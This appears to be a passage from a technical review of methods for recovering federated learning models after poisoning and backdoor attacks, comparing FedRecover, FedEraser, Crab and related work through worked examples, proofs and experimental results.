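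A recovery method's score should be close to the retrained model's, not to zero. Wen and colleagues interpret lower scores as a sign that a method may have forgotten too much and harmed the model's performance on the remaining clients' data. The measure is also of little use for some poisoning attacks. In a Trim attack, the malicious clients construct their updates directly, so the model may have no examples from them to memorize. For a backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) measures the remaining harm more directly.

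## Can the server estimate what honest clients would have sent?

FedRecover follows the same procedure as retraining, but the server estimates most of the clients' updates from the updates it stored during the original training. Cao and colleagues presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023 and describe their work as the first systematic study of recovering a federated model from poisoning.

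The server needs a list of the detected malicious clients and a record of the global model and every client's update in each round of the original training. FedRecover works with any detector and any aggregation rule.

### The estimate

The server goes back to the untrained model from which the original training started and repeats the training round by round. In most rounds it estimates the update of each remaining client i as

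ĝi(t) = ḡi(t) + H̃i(t) · (ŵ(t) − w̄(t))

This is the earlier equation for correcting a stored update, except that H̃i(t) only approximates the client's Hessian. ḡi(t) is the stored update, w̄(t) is the poisoned model from that round and ŵ(t) is the recovered one. The server uses the original aggregation rule to combine the estimates, then updates the recovered model as in normal training.

The formula gives the client's gradient exactly, however far apart the two models are, if it uses the average Hessian over the straight line between them. Cao and colleagues call this average the integrated Hessian. Suppose a model has one parameter w and a client's gradient is w². The gradient is 1 at w = 1 and 9 at w = 3, and its slope, 2w, rises from 2 to 6 between those points. Using the slope at the start would predict a gradient of 1 + 2 · 2 = 5 at w = 3, and using the slope at the end would predict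 13. Using the average slope of 4 gives the correct value, 1 + 4 · 2 = 9.

In the two-parameter example, the honest gradient is a − 1 for the parameter a and 0 for the backdoor parameter b. Its slope is therefore 1 for a and 0 for b everywhere, so no averaging is necessary. The table applies the formula to a in the first three rounds.

| Round | a in the poisoned run | Stored honest gradient | a in the recovery | Estimated gradient | a after the round |
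|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.167 | −1.167 | 0.5 | −1.167 + 0.667 = −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.278 | −1.278 | 0.75 | −1.278 + 1.028 = −0.25 | 0.875 |

Retraining from scratch produces exactly the same values. The correction removes the part of each stored gradient that came from honest clients counteracting the attacker. For b, the stored gradients and the slope are both 0, so b stays at 0 even though it keeps rising in the poisoned run.

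Replaying the stored updates without correction amounts to setting H̃ to 0, which is why it overshot. A smaller error in H̃ is also harmful. If the server set H̃ to 0.8 instead of 1 for a, a would reach 1.36 after ten rounds instead of 0.999. The formula multiplies the error in H̃ by the gap between the two models, which widens from 0.67 in the second round to about 1.8 in the tenth.

### Approximating the Hessian with L-BFGS

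A neural network's Hessian is too large to compute, but the server only needs its product with one vector, the difference between the two models. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, can approximate this product from a few earlier observations without building the matrix.

*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) had already combined L-BFGS with the same formula to delete training examples from non-federated models. FedRecover uses its L-BFGS code.

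An observation consists of two vectors from a round in which the client computed a new update during the recovery. Δw is the difference between the recovered and the poisoned model in that round, and Δg is the difference between the client's new update and its stored one. Together they show how the client's gradient responds when the model moves in one particular direction. With a single observation, L-BFGS approximates the product for a new difference v as

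H̃v = σv − σ · Δw · ⟨Δw, v⟩/⟨Δw, Δw⟩ + Δg · ⟨Δg, v⟩/⟨Δg, Δw⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The number σ is ⟨Δg, Δw⟩/⟨Δw, Δw⟩, the average slope of the gradient in the observed direction. The term σv is a crude guess that the slope is the same in every direction. For the part of v that points along Δw, the middle term removes this guess and the last term replaces it with the observed response. If v equals Δw, the first two terms cancel and the result is Δg, as it should be. The guess remains in directions that the client's updates have not yet covered.

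FedRecover keeps the two most recent observations for each client. By Wu and colleagues' count, the product then takes about 13 arithmetic operations per parameter, plus a small amount of work that does not depend on model size.

The server's crude estimate can let a little of a backdoor back in. In the two-parameter example, suppose the clients compute exact updates in the first three rounds and the server estimates the fourth from its observations in rounds 2 and 3. The recovered and poisoned models now differ by 1.227 in a and by −0.5 in b. The correct response is 1.227 for a and 0 for b, but L-BFGS gives about 1.20 and −0.09. The models differed in both a and b in each observation, so the algorithm cannot fully separate the two effects and assigns some slope to b. The server therefore raises b by just over 0.04, and honest training will not lower it again. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST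 tests, the attack success rate (ASR) after recovery was at most about 1%, so any leak in those tests must have been small.

Wu and colleagues had an easier problem because they removed only a small share of the training examples, which kept the old and new models close together, and they could compute the removed examples' gradients directly. A federated server has no access to the data, and an attack can drive the poisoned model far from the clean one. FedRecover approximates a separate Hessian for each client because a shared one like FLDetector's is too crude to estimate the clients' updates in this setting.

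### When clients still compute exact updates

L-BFGS needs observations to start, and old ones become less accurate as the models change. Errors also carry over because the server computes each estimate at a model that earlier estimates helped produce. FedRecover limits these errors by asking clients for exact updates at certain points.

In the warm-up, all remaining clients compute exact updates for the first 20 rounds. These updates supply the initial observations and start the recovered model on the same path as retraining. Cao and colleagues found that a longer warm-up hardly changed accuracy.

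After the warm-up, the clients compute an exact update every tenth round. This gives the model an error-free step and renews the observations. The test error hardly changed for intervals of up to ten rounds, but it began to rise when the interval became too long.

Between these rounds, the server checks every estimate for unusually large values. If any entry exceeds a threshold, the server requests an exact update from that client alone, a step Cao and colleagues call abnormality fixing. To set the threshold, the server takes the remaining clients' stored updates from each round and finds a value that at most one entry in a million exceeds. It then uses the highest of these values. A lower threshold would catch more bad estimates but require more work from the clients.

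The last five rounds, the final tuning, use exact updates again so that the last changes to the model don't come from estimates. In the example where the server used 0.8 instead of 1, five exact rounds would reduce *a* from 1.36 to 1.01.

For 2,000 rounds of training, the default schedule requires 222 exact rounds: 20 for warm-up, 197 for periodic corrections and 5 for final tuning. That saves each client (2,000 − 222)/2,000 = 88.9% of the updates that retraining would require. Abnormality fixing reduces the saving slightly. In one backdoor test, individual clients saved between 88.5% and 88.9%, so none computed more than about eight additional updates. Much of the saved work moves to the server, which must store the history and compute the estimates.

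### How close the recovered model is to a retrained one

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the recovered model ŵ(t) and the retrained model w(t):

‖ŵ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ q^t · ‖ŵ(0) − w(0)‖ + ηM · (1 − q^t)/(1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

M is the largest possible error in any estimated update, η is the learning rate and μ is the least curvature of the clients' loss in any direction. The proof compares the two models over one round. An exact training step multiplies the distance between them by at most q, which is less than 1, because both models move towards the same lowest point. An estimated step does the same but can also add as much as ηM to the distance.

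If both models start from the same parameters, the first term is zero. The second grows each round but levels off at ηM/(1 − q). For the parameter a in the example, η is 0.5 and μ is 1, so the limit is about 1.7M. Using 0.8 for the Hessian produces errors of up to 0.375 in the estimated gradient, so the theorem's limit on the distance is 0.64. The actual distance settles at 0.375. More rounds of the same kind would not reduce it, because the recovered model converges to the retrained one only when M = 0.

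The theorem assumes that the server uses FedAvg, has detected every malicious client and does not use abnormality fixing. It also assumes that the learning rate is small enough. The most restrictive assumption is strong convexity, which means that each client's loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction and therefore has only one lowest point.

Neural networks do not meet this condition. Their loss can have many low points and may be almost flat in some directions. Two retraining runs that start slightly apart can therefore end at different models, and an estimation error is not guaranteed to shrink. The two-parameter example is not strongly convex either, because the honest clients' loss does not depend on b. The small increase in b that L-BFGS caused would remain, although the corresponding error in a would fade.

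The theorem also takes M as given and does not show that L-BFGS keeps it small. Wu and colleagues did analyze the approximation itself, and proved that in their setting the distance from the retrained model shrinks faster than the share of deleted examples as that share goes to zero. But their proof also requires strong convexity and covers only small deletions, whereas recovery from poisoning may require removing 20% or 40% of the clients.

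The experiments also depart from the mathematics in two other ways. The formula for the exact update requires a gradient that changes smoothly, but one of the networks Cao and colleagues tested uses ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Their clients also computed each gradient on a random batch of data, so a stored update contains noise that the Hessian cannot correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks and rely on experiments instead.

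### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover in the same settings as the replay of stored updates, with three aggregation rules, two attacks and four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), shopping records and smartphone movement data from 30 people. By default, the server had identified all the malicious clients before recovery.

FedRecover's error and ASR were similar to those of retraining in all these settings. In the MNIST case where 40 malicious clients had defeated the trimmed mean, FedRecover and retraining both reduced the ASR from 100% to 1%, with a test error of 7%. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. It also stayed close to retraining when the MNIST data were more unevenly distributed, but after a Trim attack the saving shrank because more estimates exceeded the threshold.

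Cao and colleagues also removed the estimated rounds to test whether they help. That left only the exact rounds (warm-up, periodic corrections and final tuning), which amount to retraining for 222 rounds. The table gives the MNIST results in percent.

| Aggregation rule | Recovery | Error after Trim attack | Error after backdoor attack | ASR after backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Exact rounds only | 52 | 52 | 18 |
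| FedAvg | FedRecover | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Median | Exact rounds only | 67 | 68 | 8 |
| Median | FedRecover | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Exact rounds only | 61 | 61 | 15 |
| Trimmed mean | FedRecover | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Most of the training here clearly came from the estimated updates. The higher ASR of the shortened retraining is probably due to the model's low accuracy rather than a surviving backdoor, because the malicious clients took no part in that retraining. A model that misclassifies more than half of its ordinary inputs will also assign some triggered inputs to the attacker's class by mistake.

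Leaving out the other safeguards one at a time also raised the error after a Trim attack. All figures are percentages.

| Version | MNIST error | MNIST client saving | Shopping records error | Shopping records client saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FedRecover | 7 | 88 | 13 | 86 |
| Without final tuning | 9 | 88 | 18 | 86 |
| Without abnormality fixing | 26 | 89 | 14 | 88 |
| Without periodic correction | 37 | 93 | 35 | 97 |

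Abnormality fixing lowered the MNIST error from 26% to 7% and reduced the saving by only about one percentage point, or roughly 20 updates per client. A few very wrong estimates can evidently ruin a recovery. On the shopping records, abnormality fixing made almost no difference, but final tuning helped more. Ten repeats of that experiment confirmed that final tuning lowered the error and made the results steadier.

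Without periodic correction, the schedule contains only 25 exact rounds, so the MNIST clients should have saved almost 99%. They saved 93%, so abnormality fixing must have required more than 100 additional updates from the average client. With outdated observations, estimates went out of range far more often, and fixing the largest ones was not enough to recover the model.

### When the estimates are worth having

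The advantage over shortened retraining depends on how slowly the model learns. Cao and colleagues' MNIST clients processed only one small batch per round, so they made about 12 passes over their data in 222 rounds. The learning rate was also low, at 0.0003. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce the reported accuracy with that rate and used 0.003 in their own tests of FedRecover.

Khan and colleagues confirmed that FedRecover works well on simple datasets. On MNIST, the Trim attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% before the attack. It did less well on harder datasets, where the recovered model remained below the original accuracy by 11 percentage points on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from many writers, and by 19 points on CIFAR-10. FedRecover also fell short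 on these two datasets when nobody had attacked the original training, so the attack cannot be the only reason. They attribute the gap to larger estimation errors on complex tasks.

Uneven (non-IID) data made the estimates worse too. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap to the accuracy without an attack grew from 7 to 12.6 points when the data was distributed more unevenly, and from 8.2 to 13.3 points with a different way of dividing the data. Cao and colleagues found FedRecover robust to uneven data, but they compared it with retraining, which also loses accuracy on uneven data.

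Khan and colleagues' most serious objection is that FedRecover can do worse than plain retraining for the same amount of client work. In one test, with 40 rounds of exact updates each, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and plain retraining about 80%. This result is compatible with the ablation above. Estimated rounds can improve the model when 222 small steps leave it half-trained, but when 40 larger steps already produce a good model, errors in the estimated rounds can do more harm than the extra training does good.

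When clients trained for several passes per round, an MNIST model reached 98% accuracy within 50 rounds. The attack had little time to work and lowered accuracy only to 96%. FedRecover then recovered the model completely, however often the server requested corrections, but so did retraining with the same number of exact updates. Khan and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned, fast-converging system may not need FedRecover. The method still makes sense when clients can do only a little local work per round and would otherwise have to take part in thousands of rounds.

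Estimating these updates also requires clients that took part regularly. Cao and colleagues write that FedRecover also works when the server selects only some clients in each round. Khan and colleagues disagree for systems with very many phones or other devices, because each device takes part in only a few rounds and leaves too little history. If a client sent no update in a round, the server has no stored gradient to correct.

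The stored history also raises a privacy problem, since someone who breaks into the server after training could obtain every client's individual updates. Later methods try to keep the estimates without exposing those updates. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024), two servers estimate the updates together using protocols for secure addition and multiplication. *PDLRecover* (2025) lets each client build its own L-BFGS observations and reconstructs the estimated step from shares distributed among the participants. In both methods, the estimates are still approximate. PDLRecover also uses exact steps periodically and at the end because outdated observations make the Hessian inaccurate. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) uses the same estimate to predict what clients should send during recovery.

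### Recovering only the last few rounds

FedRecover repeats the whole training, even if the attack began near the end. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies the same estimate to a window of ten rounds. If a detector similar to FLDetector finds malicious clients in a window, the server removes them and reconstructs the model for that window only.

The remaining clients compute exact updates in the first two and last two rounds of the window, and the server requests a correction every three rounds in between. According to the published pseudocode, six of the ten rounds are exact, so the clients save at most 40% of the work within a window. FedRecover saves much more of each client's work relative to full retraining, because the fixed part of that work is spread over 2,000 rounds. Recovery over a short window can still finish sooner than retraining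 because it has so few rounds.

Shaaban and colleagues tested the method after a coordinated attack that mixed disturbed gradients with label flipping. With 5% to 45% malicious clients, the recovered models reached 88% to 93% accuracy on MNIST and 77% to 86% on Fashion-MNIST. The method saved clients 11% to 38% of the updates. It saved less when the attack started later, probably because the server had fewer rounds left in which to use estimates.

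The table gives the computation time on MNIST in minutes.

| Malicious clients | Attack begins in round | Window recovery | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.81 | 3.05 |
| 15% | 30 | 0.83 | 3.17 |
| 35% | 1 | 2.49 | 3.10 |
| 35% | 30 | 0.84 | 3.20 |

The abstract claims that recovery takes at least 20 times less computation than retraining, but the paper's timings show a speed-up of at most about 3.8 times, and only 1.2 times when 35% of clients are malicious and attack from the first round. Shaaban and colleagues did not compare their method with FedRecover, so the tests do not show whether the shorter window reduces accuracy. An ablation varied the number of exact rounds but reported only the server's computation. This fell with more exact rounds, as one would expect when the server has fewer updates to estimate.

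The shorter window also brings back the problem with restoring an earlier model. If the detector misses the attackers in one window and catches them in the next, the server starts from a poisoned model, and a backdoor may survive the recovery. Shaaban and colleagues' recovery tests do not show whether one would, because they planted no trigger and measured only accuracy.

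## Can retraining be shortened by reusing old updates or an earlier model?

FedRecover reduces the clients' work by having the server estimate most of the updates. FedEraser and Crab require real updates from the honest clients in every recovery round, but they need fewer or shorter rounds than full retraining. FedEraser starts from an untrained model, while Crab starts from a later model that the attackers have supposedly not influenced much.

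### How FedEraser works

Liu, Ma and colleagues presented FedEraser in *Federated Unlearning* in December 2020 and describe it as the first method of its kind. During the original training, the server stores all clients' updates from every Δt-th round. To remove a client, it returns to the untrained model and works through the stored rounds in order:

1. Each remaining client trains the current recovered model on its own data, but for fewer passes than in the original training, and sends the server the resulting change.
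2. The server rescales this change to the length of the client's stored update from that round.
3. The server averages the rescaled updates, giving clients with more data more weight.
4. The server adds the average to the model and moves on to the next stored round.

The server can reuse the remaining clients' updates from the first stored round as they are, because the clients computed them from the untrained model, which the removed client had not yet influenced.

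The formula for the second step is

Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û / ‖Û‖

where U is the stored update, Û is the new one and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The new update supplies the direction of the step, and the stored update supplies its length. A client that trains only briefly usually covers only part of the distance, and the rescaling makes up for this.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a client's stored update is (3, 4), which has length 5. The client trains briefly on the recovered model and sends a new update, (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The server multiplies the new update by 5 to match the stored one's length, which gives a calibrated update of (4, −3). This lowers the second parameter by 3, whereas the stored update would have raised it by 4. Such a reversal could occur if the client was originally counteracting an attacker who pushed the second parameter down.

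If clients do a share r of their original local training, FedEraser should be Δt/r times as fast as retraining. Liu, Ma and colleagues chose r = 0.5 and Δt = 2, which gives an expected speed-up of 4. They measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 on four datasets.

### Why leaving clients are easier to remove than attackers

FedEraser was mainly a response to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which give people the right to have their data erased. Liu, Ma and colleagues mention data poisoning as another use, but their experiments remove one ordinary client out of 20 and include no attack. On average, the unlearned model's test accuracy was within 0.61 percentage points of the retrained model's.

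The FedEraser paper also tested replaying the stored updates without calibration. This reached 91.3% accuracy on shopping records, compared with 94.9% for retraining, and 40.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.2% for FedEraser. In Cao and colleagues' recovery tests, a similar replay did little better than random guessing. One likely reason for the worse result is that removing a single honest client changes the course of training much less than removing a group of attackers, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

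An attack can also make the stored lengths misleading. When an ordinary client leaves, the other clients' stored updates usually shrink as the original model converges, so their lengths suit the recovery. During an attack, honest clients may keep sending large updates because they are counteracting the malicious ones.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the accuracy parameter *a* should settle at 1, but the stored honest gradients grow from 1 to almost 1.5 in size. If the server calibrates every round, FedEraser always moves *a* in the right direction, but its steps are too large for *a* to settle. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.08 and back to 0.44, and by the tenth round it swings between about 0.40 and 1.15. This is much nearer the target than the 6.76 that an uncalibrated replay produced, and a few ordinary training rounds would bring *a* close to 1. The backdoor parameter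 *b* stays at 0.

A backdoor attack should cause less trouble of this kind, because the attackers also train on clean data and so the other clients' updates counteract theirs less. *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested FedEraser on models with a backdoor. Its third dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ASR before removal | ASR after retraining | ASR after FedEraser | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after FedEraser |
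|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.9 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| SVHN | 98.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 |

FedEraser removed the backdoor as thoroughly as retraining did. Fine-tuning the poisoned CIFAR-10 model, by contrast, left its attack success rate (ASR) at 93.5%. An ASR of around 10% does not indicate a surviving backdoor if the test includes images that really belong to the attacker's target class, because labelling them correctly counts as attack success and they make up about a tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset.

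### How many rounds FedEraser can skip

A longer interval between stored rounds saves storage and time. With Δt = 10, Liu, Ma and colleagues report a speed-up of about 12, less than the 20 expected from the formula. They also found that the model became more accurate on the removed client's data as the interval grew, and suggest that some of the client's influence remained.

The shopping records do not clearly support this explanation. Accuracy on the removed client's data rose from 81.3% to 93.7%, but accuracy on unrelated test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may just have become better at the task.

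The server can also skip the rounds before a removed client joined. *Federated Unlearning: A Survey on Methods, Design Guidelines, and Evaluation Metrics* describes FedEraser as calibrating only the updates made after that client joined. This is safe because a client cannot have influenced the model before joining, and the server knows when it joined. If an attacker was present from the start, the server can skip no rounds this way, even if the attacker behaved honestly at first.

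### Which updates Crab stores

Jiang, Shen and colleagues developed Crab specifically to recover models from poisoning attacks (*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2024; published in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security, 2025). Crab uses FedEraser's calibration formula but chooses the stored rounds by importance instead of at fixed intervals.

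The server first keeps all updates in a temporary buffer. It closes the buffer and starts a new one each time the model's loss has fallen by a share α, which Jiang and colleagues set to 10%. They call the rounds in one buffer a time window. If the loss falls by a share γ over the whole training, the number of windows is

log(1 − γ) / log(1 − α)

rounded down. A total reduction of 90% gives 21 windows. In a training run of 40 rounds, a window then contains fewer than two rounds on average, which leaves the server little to choose from. Longer training would give it more choice.

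Within each window, the server measures how much the model's predictions changed from one round to the next. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = Σ p(Mi) · log( p(Mi) / p(Mi+1) )

Here p(Mi) is the distribution that the model from round i assigns to the training data. The server keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest values and discards the rest. The definition refers to the full training data, which the server in a federated system does not have. In practice, the server would need help from the clients or a proxy dataset to compute both these values and the loss that determines the windows.

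For each round it keeps, the server then scores every client by the cosine similarity between the client's update g and the combined update G:

score = ⟨g, G⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖G‖)

The score is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server stores the updates of the 70% of clients with the highest scores. Together, the two selections keep 0.6 · 0.7 = 42% of all updates. With 20 clients and 40 rounds, Crab stores 336 updates, while FedRecover stores all 800. FedEraser would store 400 at its default interval, so Crab saves only a little storage compared with it.

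Choosing clients by similarity is risky because the server does not yet know who is malicious. If the attackers dominate the combined update, their updates get high similarity scores. With 10 malicious clients out of 20, all 10 could be among the 14 whose updates the server stores, leaving only four honest clients for that round of recovery.

Attackers who push against the majority cause the opposite problem. Suppose nine honest clients send 1 for a single parameter and a malicious client sends −4. The attacker halves the step, because the average is 0.5 instead of 1. But its update has a similarity of −1, so the server doesn't keep it. When the server later uses its records to measure the attacker's influence, it finds none in that round. Jiang and colleagues interpret a missing update as a sign that the client had a negligible effect, which is wrong in this example.

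### How Crab chooses an earlier model

Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server looks for the latest stored model that they have not affected too much. For each stored round, it calculates the influence of a group of clients C:

I(C) = Σ (|Dc| / |D|) · (gc − Gprev)

The sum runs over the clients in the group. |Dc| is the size of client c's dataset, |D| is the total for the group, gc is the client's update and Gprev is the combined update from the previous stored round. The server then adds up how much the malicious clients changed this influence in every stored round up to j:

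S(j) = Σ ‖I(all stored clients) − I(honest stored clients)‖

It compares the result with a threshold based on the honest clients' accumulated influence:

Φ(j) = β · Σ ‖I(honest stored clients)‖

Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.3. Their formula for Φ omits the length signs, but without them the server would be comparing a number with a vector. The server restores the latest stored model for which S(j) is at most Φ(j).

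From there, recovery works as in FedEraser. The honest clients train the restored model on their own data, and the server rescales their updates to the stored lengths, averages them and applies the result to the model. This process repeats for every later round in the server's records. Crab therefore has the same problem as FedEraser when an attack has inflated the stored lengths.

### What "certified" means

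Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they derive an upper limit on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one:

‖M̃r − Mτ‖ ≤ √( η · [ (F(M̃0) − F(M*)) · (r + τ) + (L/2) · η² · G² · (r · Σσ² + τ) ] )

M̃r is Crab's model after r recovery rounds, and Mτ is the retrained model after the corresponding number of rounds, τ. M̃0 is the restored model, M* is the best possible model, F is the loss and η is the learning rate. σ is the factor by which the server scales the clients' new updates in a given round, and the sum runs over the recovery rounds.

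The theorem assumes that the loss and its gradient each change by at most a constant times the distance between two models, where L is the constant for the gradient. It also assumes that the clients' gradients have a length of at most G and are correct on average. Unlike FedRecover's theorem, it does not require the loss to have a single lowest point, so it fits neural networks better. But if the server has stored updates from only a few honest clients with unusual data, their gradients will not be correct on average for all the honest clients.

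The proof bounds how far each model can move from M̃0 and adds the two bounds, so the combined bound would hold even if the models moved in opposite directions. It grows with the number of rounds, whereas FedRecover's bound levels off.

A more serious weakness is that the "train-from-scratch" model in the proof starts from M̃0, the same restored model that Crab uses. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the damage already present in that model. In the two-parameter example, if the server restores a model with b = 0.5, both Crab and the proof's "retraining" leave b at 0.5. The distance between them in b is then zero even though the backdoor remains.

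The last step of the proof also contains two mistakes. It uses the inequality √A + √B ≤ √(A + B), which fails, for example, when A and B are both 1, since the left side is 2 and the right side is about 1.4. It also replaces τ² with τ. Correcting these mistakes makes the limit larger but does not remove it.

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, give a stronger kind of certificate. Their server also restores an earlier model, but then adds random noise to every parameter before the remaining clients continue training. For any set of possible models, let P be the probability that the noisy model belongs to it, and let Q be the same probability if the removed client had never taken part. The guarantee is that

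P ≤ e^ε · Q + δ and Q ≤ e^ε · P + δ

When ε and δ are small, the restored model reveals almost nothing about whether the client contributed to it. Crab adds no noise and does not provide this guarantee.

SIFU's server chooses the model by calculating a limit on how far the client can have moved it by round n:

Ψ(n) = Σ B^((n−s−1)K) · Δ(s)

The sum runs over the earlier rounds s. Δ(s) is how much the client changed the average in round s, and K is the number of local training steps per round. B describes how an early disturbance grows or shrinks during later training. For neural network losses, B is greater than 1, so the limit can grow very quickly. The server then has to restore a very early model or add a lot of noise. Crab's measure has no such factor, so it can underestimate a disturbance that later training has amplified.

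### How Crab performed

Jiang and colleagues trained models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 40 rounds, using FedAvg with 20 clients and five local passes per round. They made 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. The backdoor trigger was a white 4 × 4-pixel square, and the attackers' target was class 0. Their "Trim attack" was cruder than Fang and colleagues' original: it added noise to a random 10% of the parameters or replaced them with random numbers.

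When half the clients planted a backdoor, the MNIST model's accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. Crab's model therefore makes almost twice as many errors as the retrained one, though Jiang and colleagues call the difference only a 5% decrease. The attack success rate fell to around 10% on all three datasets. A clean model would score about the same, because Jiang and colleagues also counted pictures that really belong to class 0.

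The table gives Crab's accuracy in percent and the time per recovery round in seconds. The backdoor results are for 50% malicious clients.

| Dataset | Crab after backdoor | Crab after Trim attack | Retraining, time per round | FedRecover, time per round | Crab, time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.1 | 89.4 | 1.47 | 2.67 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.0 | 87.7 | 7.25 | 8.93 | 4.68 |
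| CIFAR-10 | 46.6 | 63.1 | 12.14 | 15.14 | 11.64 |

Crab also needs fewer rounds than retraining. It stores 24 of the 40 training rounds. When half the clients were malicious, it restored the model from round 2 or 3, which left about 22 recovery rounds. On CIFAR-10, these would take roughly 260 seconds, compared with 486 seconds for retraining.

Jiang and colleagues report that FedRecover was much less accurate than Crab on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 after the backdoor attack, and that its loss often jumped to extreme values. However, a 40-round test puts FedRecover at a disadvantage, because warm-up and final tuning take up 25 rounds under Cao and colleagues' default schedule, leaving fewer than 15 in which the server could estimate clients' updates. The simulated times also leave out the slow connections that FedRecover is meant to avoid.

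Crab performed worse when the server stored fewer rounds. With only 30% of the rounds kept, its accuracy was at its lowest and the attack success rate rose to almost 15%. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3, which allows a later starting point, lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy fluctuated and clearly declined. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model restored at that setting already contained the backdoor.

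### When a rollback saves work

A rollback can save more retraining the later the attack began. Suppose the original training took 200 rounds and the server knows the first malicious round. It can restore the model from the end of the previous round and repeat the rest without the attackers. The table shows how many rounds the server would have to run, first if it repeats every remaining round and then if it uses only 60% of them, as Crab does.

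| Attack begins in round | Clean rounds kept | Rounds to repeat | Saving | Rounds to repeat with Crab's selection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 120 | 40% |
| 20 | 19 | 181 | 9.5% | 109 | 45.5% |
| 150 | 149 | 51 | 74.5% | 31 | 84.5% |

If the attack began in round 20, the rollback saves little work, and most of Crab's saving comes from skipping rounds. The rollback alone saves almost three quarters of the work if the attack began in round 150.

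Crab does not know when the attack began, and its threshold can go wrong precisely when a rollback would be most useful. The threshold grows with every honest round, so a long clean history lets the attackers have more influence before the server rejects a model. For example, suppose the honest clients add 1 to their accumulated influence in every round, and the attackers add 1 to theirs in every round of the attack. After k clean rounds, the server accepts the model from round j if

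j − k ≤ 0.3 · j

With 19 clean rounds, it accepts models up to round 27, so the restored model includes updates from eight poisoned rounds. With 149 clean rounds, it accepts models up to round 212, but training ended at round 200, so the server would keep the fully poisoned model.

These numbers depend on the assumption of constant influence. If honest updates shrink during training, as they usually do, more of the honest influence comes from the early rounds, which can make the threshold even looser for a late attack. Jiang and colleagues do not report a test with a delayed attack. Fraboni and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed limit on Ψ, but their measure also counts a client's normal contributions from before it became malicious, so it may discard many clean rounds.

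A weak attack also leads Crab to select a later model because the malicious clients have less measured influence. This is reasonable if the attack only slowed training, since the honest clients can correct the remaining error. It is riskier with a backdoor, because the size of an update does not show how it changes the model's behavior.

A server could instead watch for damage during training. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes discarding a round if the average loss clients report exceeds the previous round's by more than a set factor. The server then returns to the last approved model. This can undo a sudden collapse before many rounds build on it. But the check can miss a backdoor, which barely changes the loss on clean data, or an untargeted attack slow enough to stay below the limit in every round.

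If the attackers were active from the first round, rolling back to a model they had not influenced means retraining from scratch. Crab can still start from a later model if some malicious influence is acceptable. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, where the original training took 40 rounds, Crab restored models from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, which avoided at most 18% of the rounds. When half the clients were malicious, it restored models from rounds 2 or 3, which avoided at most 8%.

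## Can the malicious contribution be subtracted from the poisoned model?

If the attackers were active from the first round, the server has no clean earlier model to restore. It can instead keep the final model and subtract what the malicious clients added to it. This takes almost no time, but it usually damages the model, so most methods also repair it.

### Plain subtraction

Suppose each client sends the change that its local training made to the model, and the server adds the average of the n changes in every round. Client i has then contributed one nth of each of its updates to the final model w(T), and the server can remove them all in one step:

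w′ = w(T) − (1/n) · Σ Δi(t)

Δi(t) is the client's update in round t, and the sum runs over all rounds. If the clients send gradients instead, the server subtracts them during training, so it has to add them back to undo the contribution: w′ = w(T) + (η/n) · Σ gi(t).

Since only the sum matters, the server does not need to keep the individual updates. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) stores one running sum per client. In its simulation, 100 cars jointly train a model to recognise road conditions from camera pictures, with 20 cars taking part in each of 60 rounds. One of the networks, ResNet-18, takes up about 43 MB, so 100 running sums need 4.3 GB, whereas all 1,200 individual updates would need 51 GB. However, the server can then only remove a client's whole contribution. If a car behaved honestly for 40 rounds before malware took it over, the server has to remove its honest updates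 as well.

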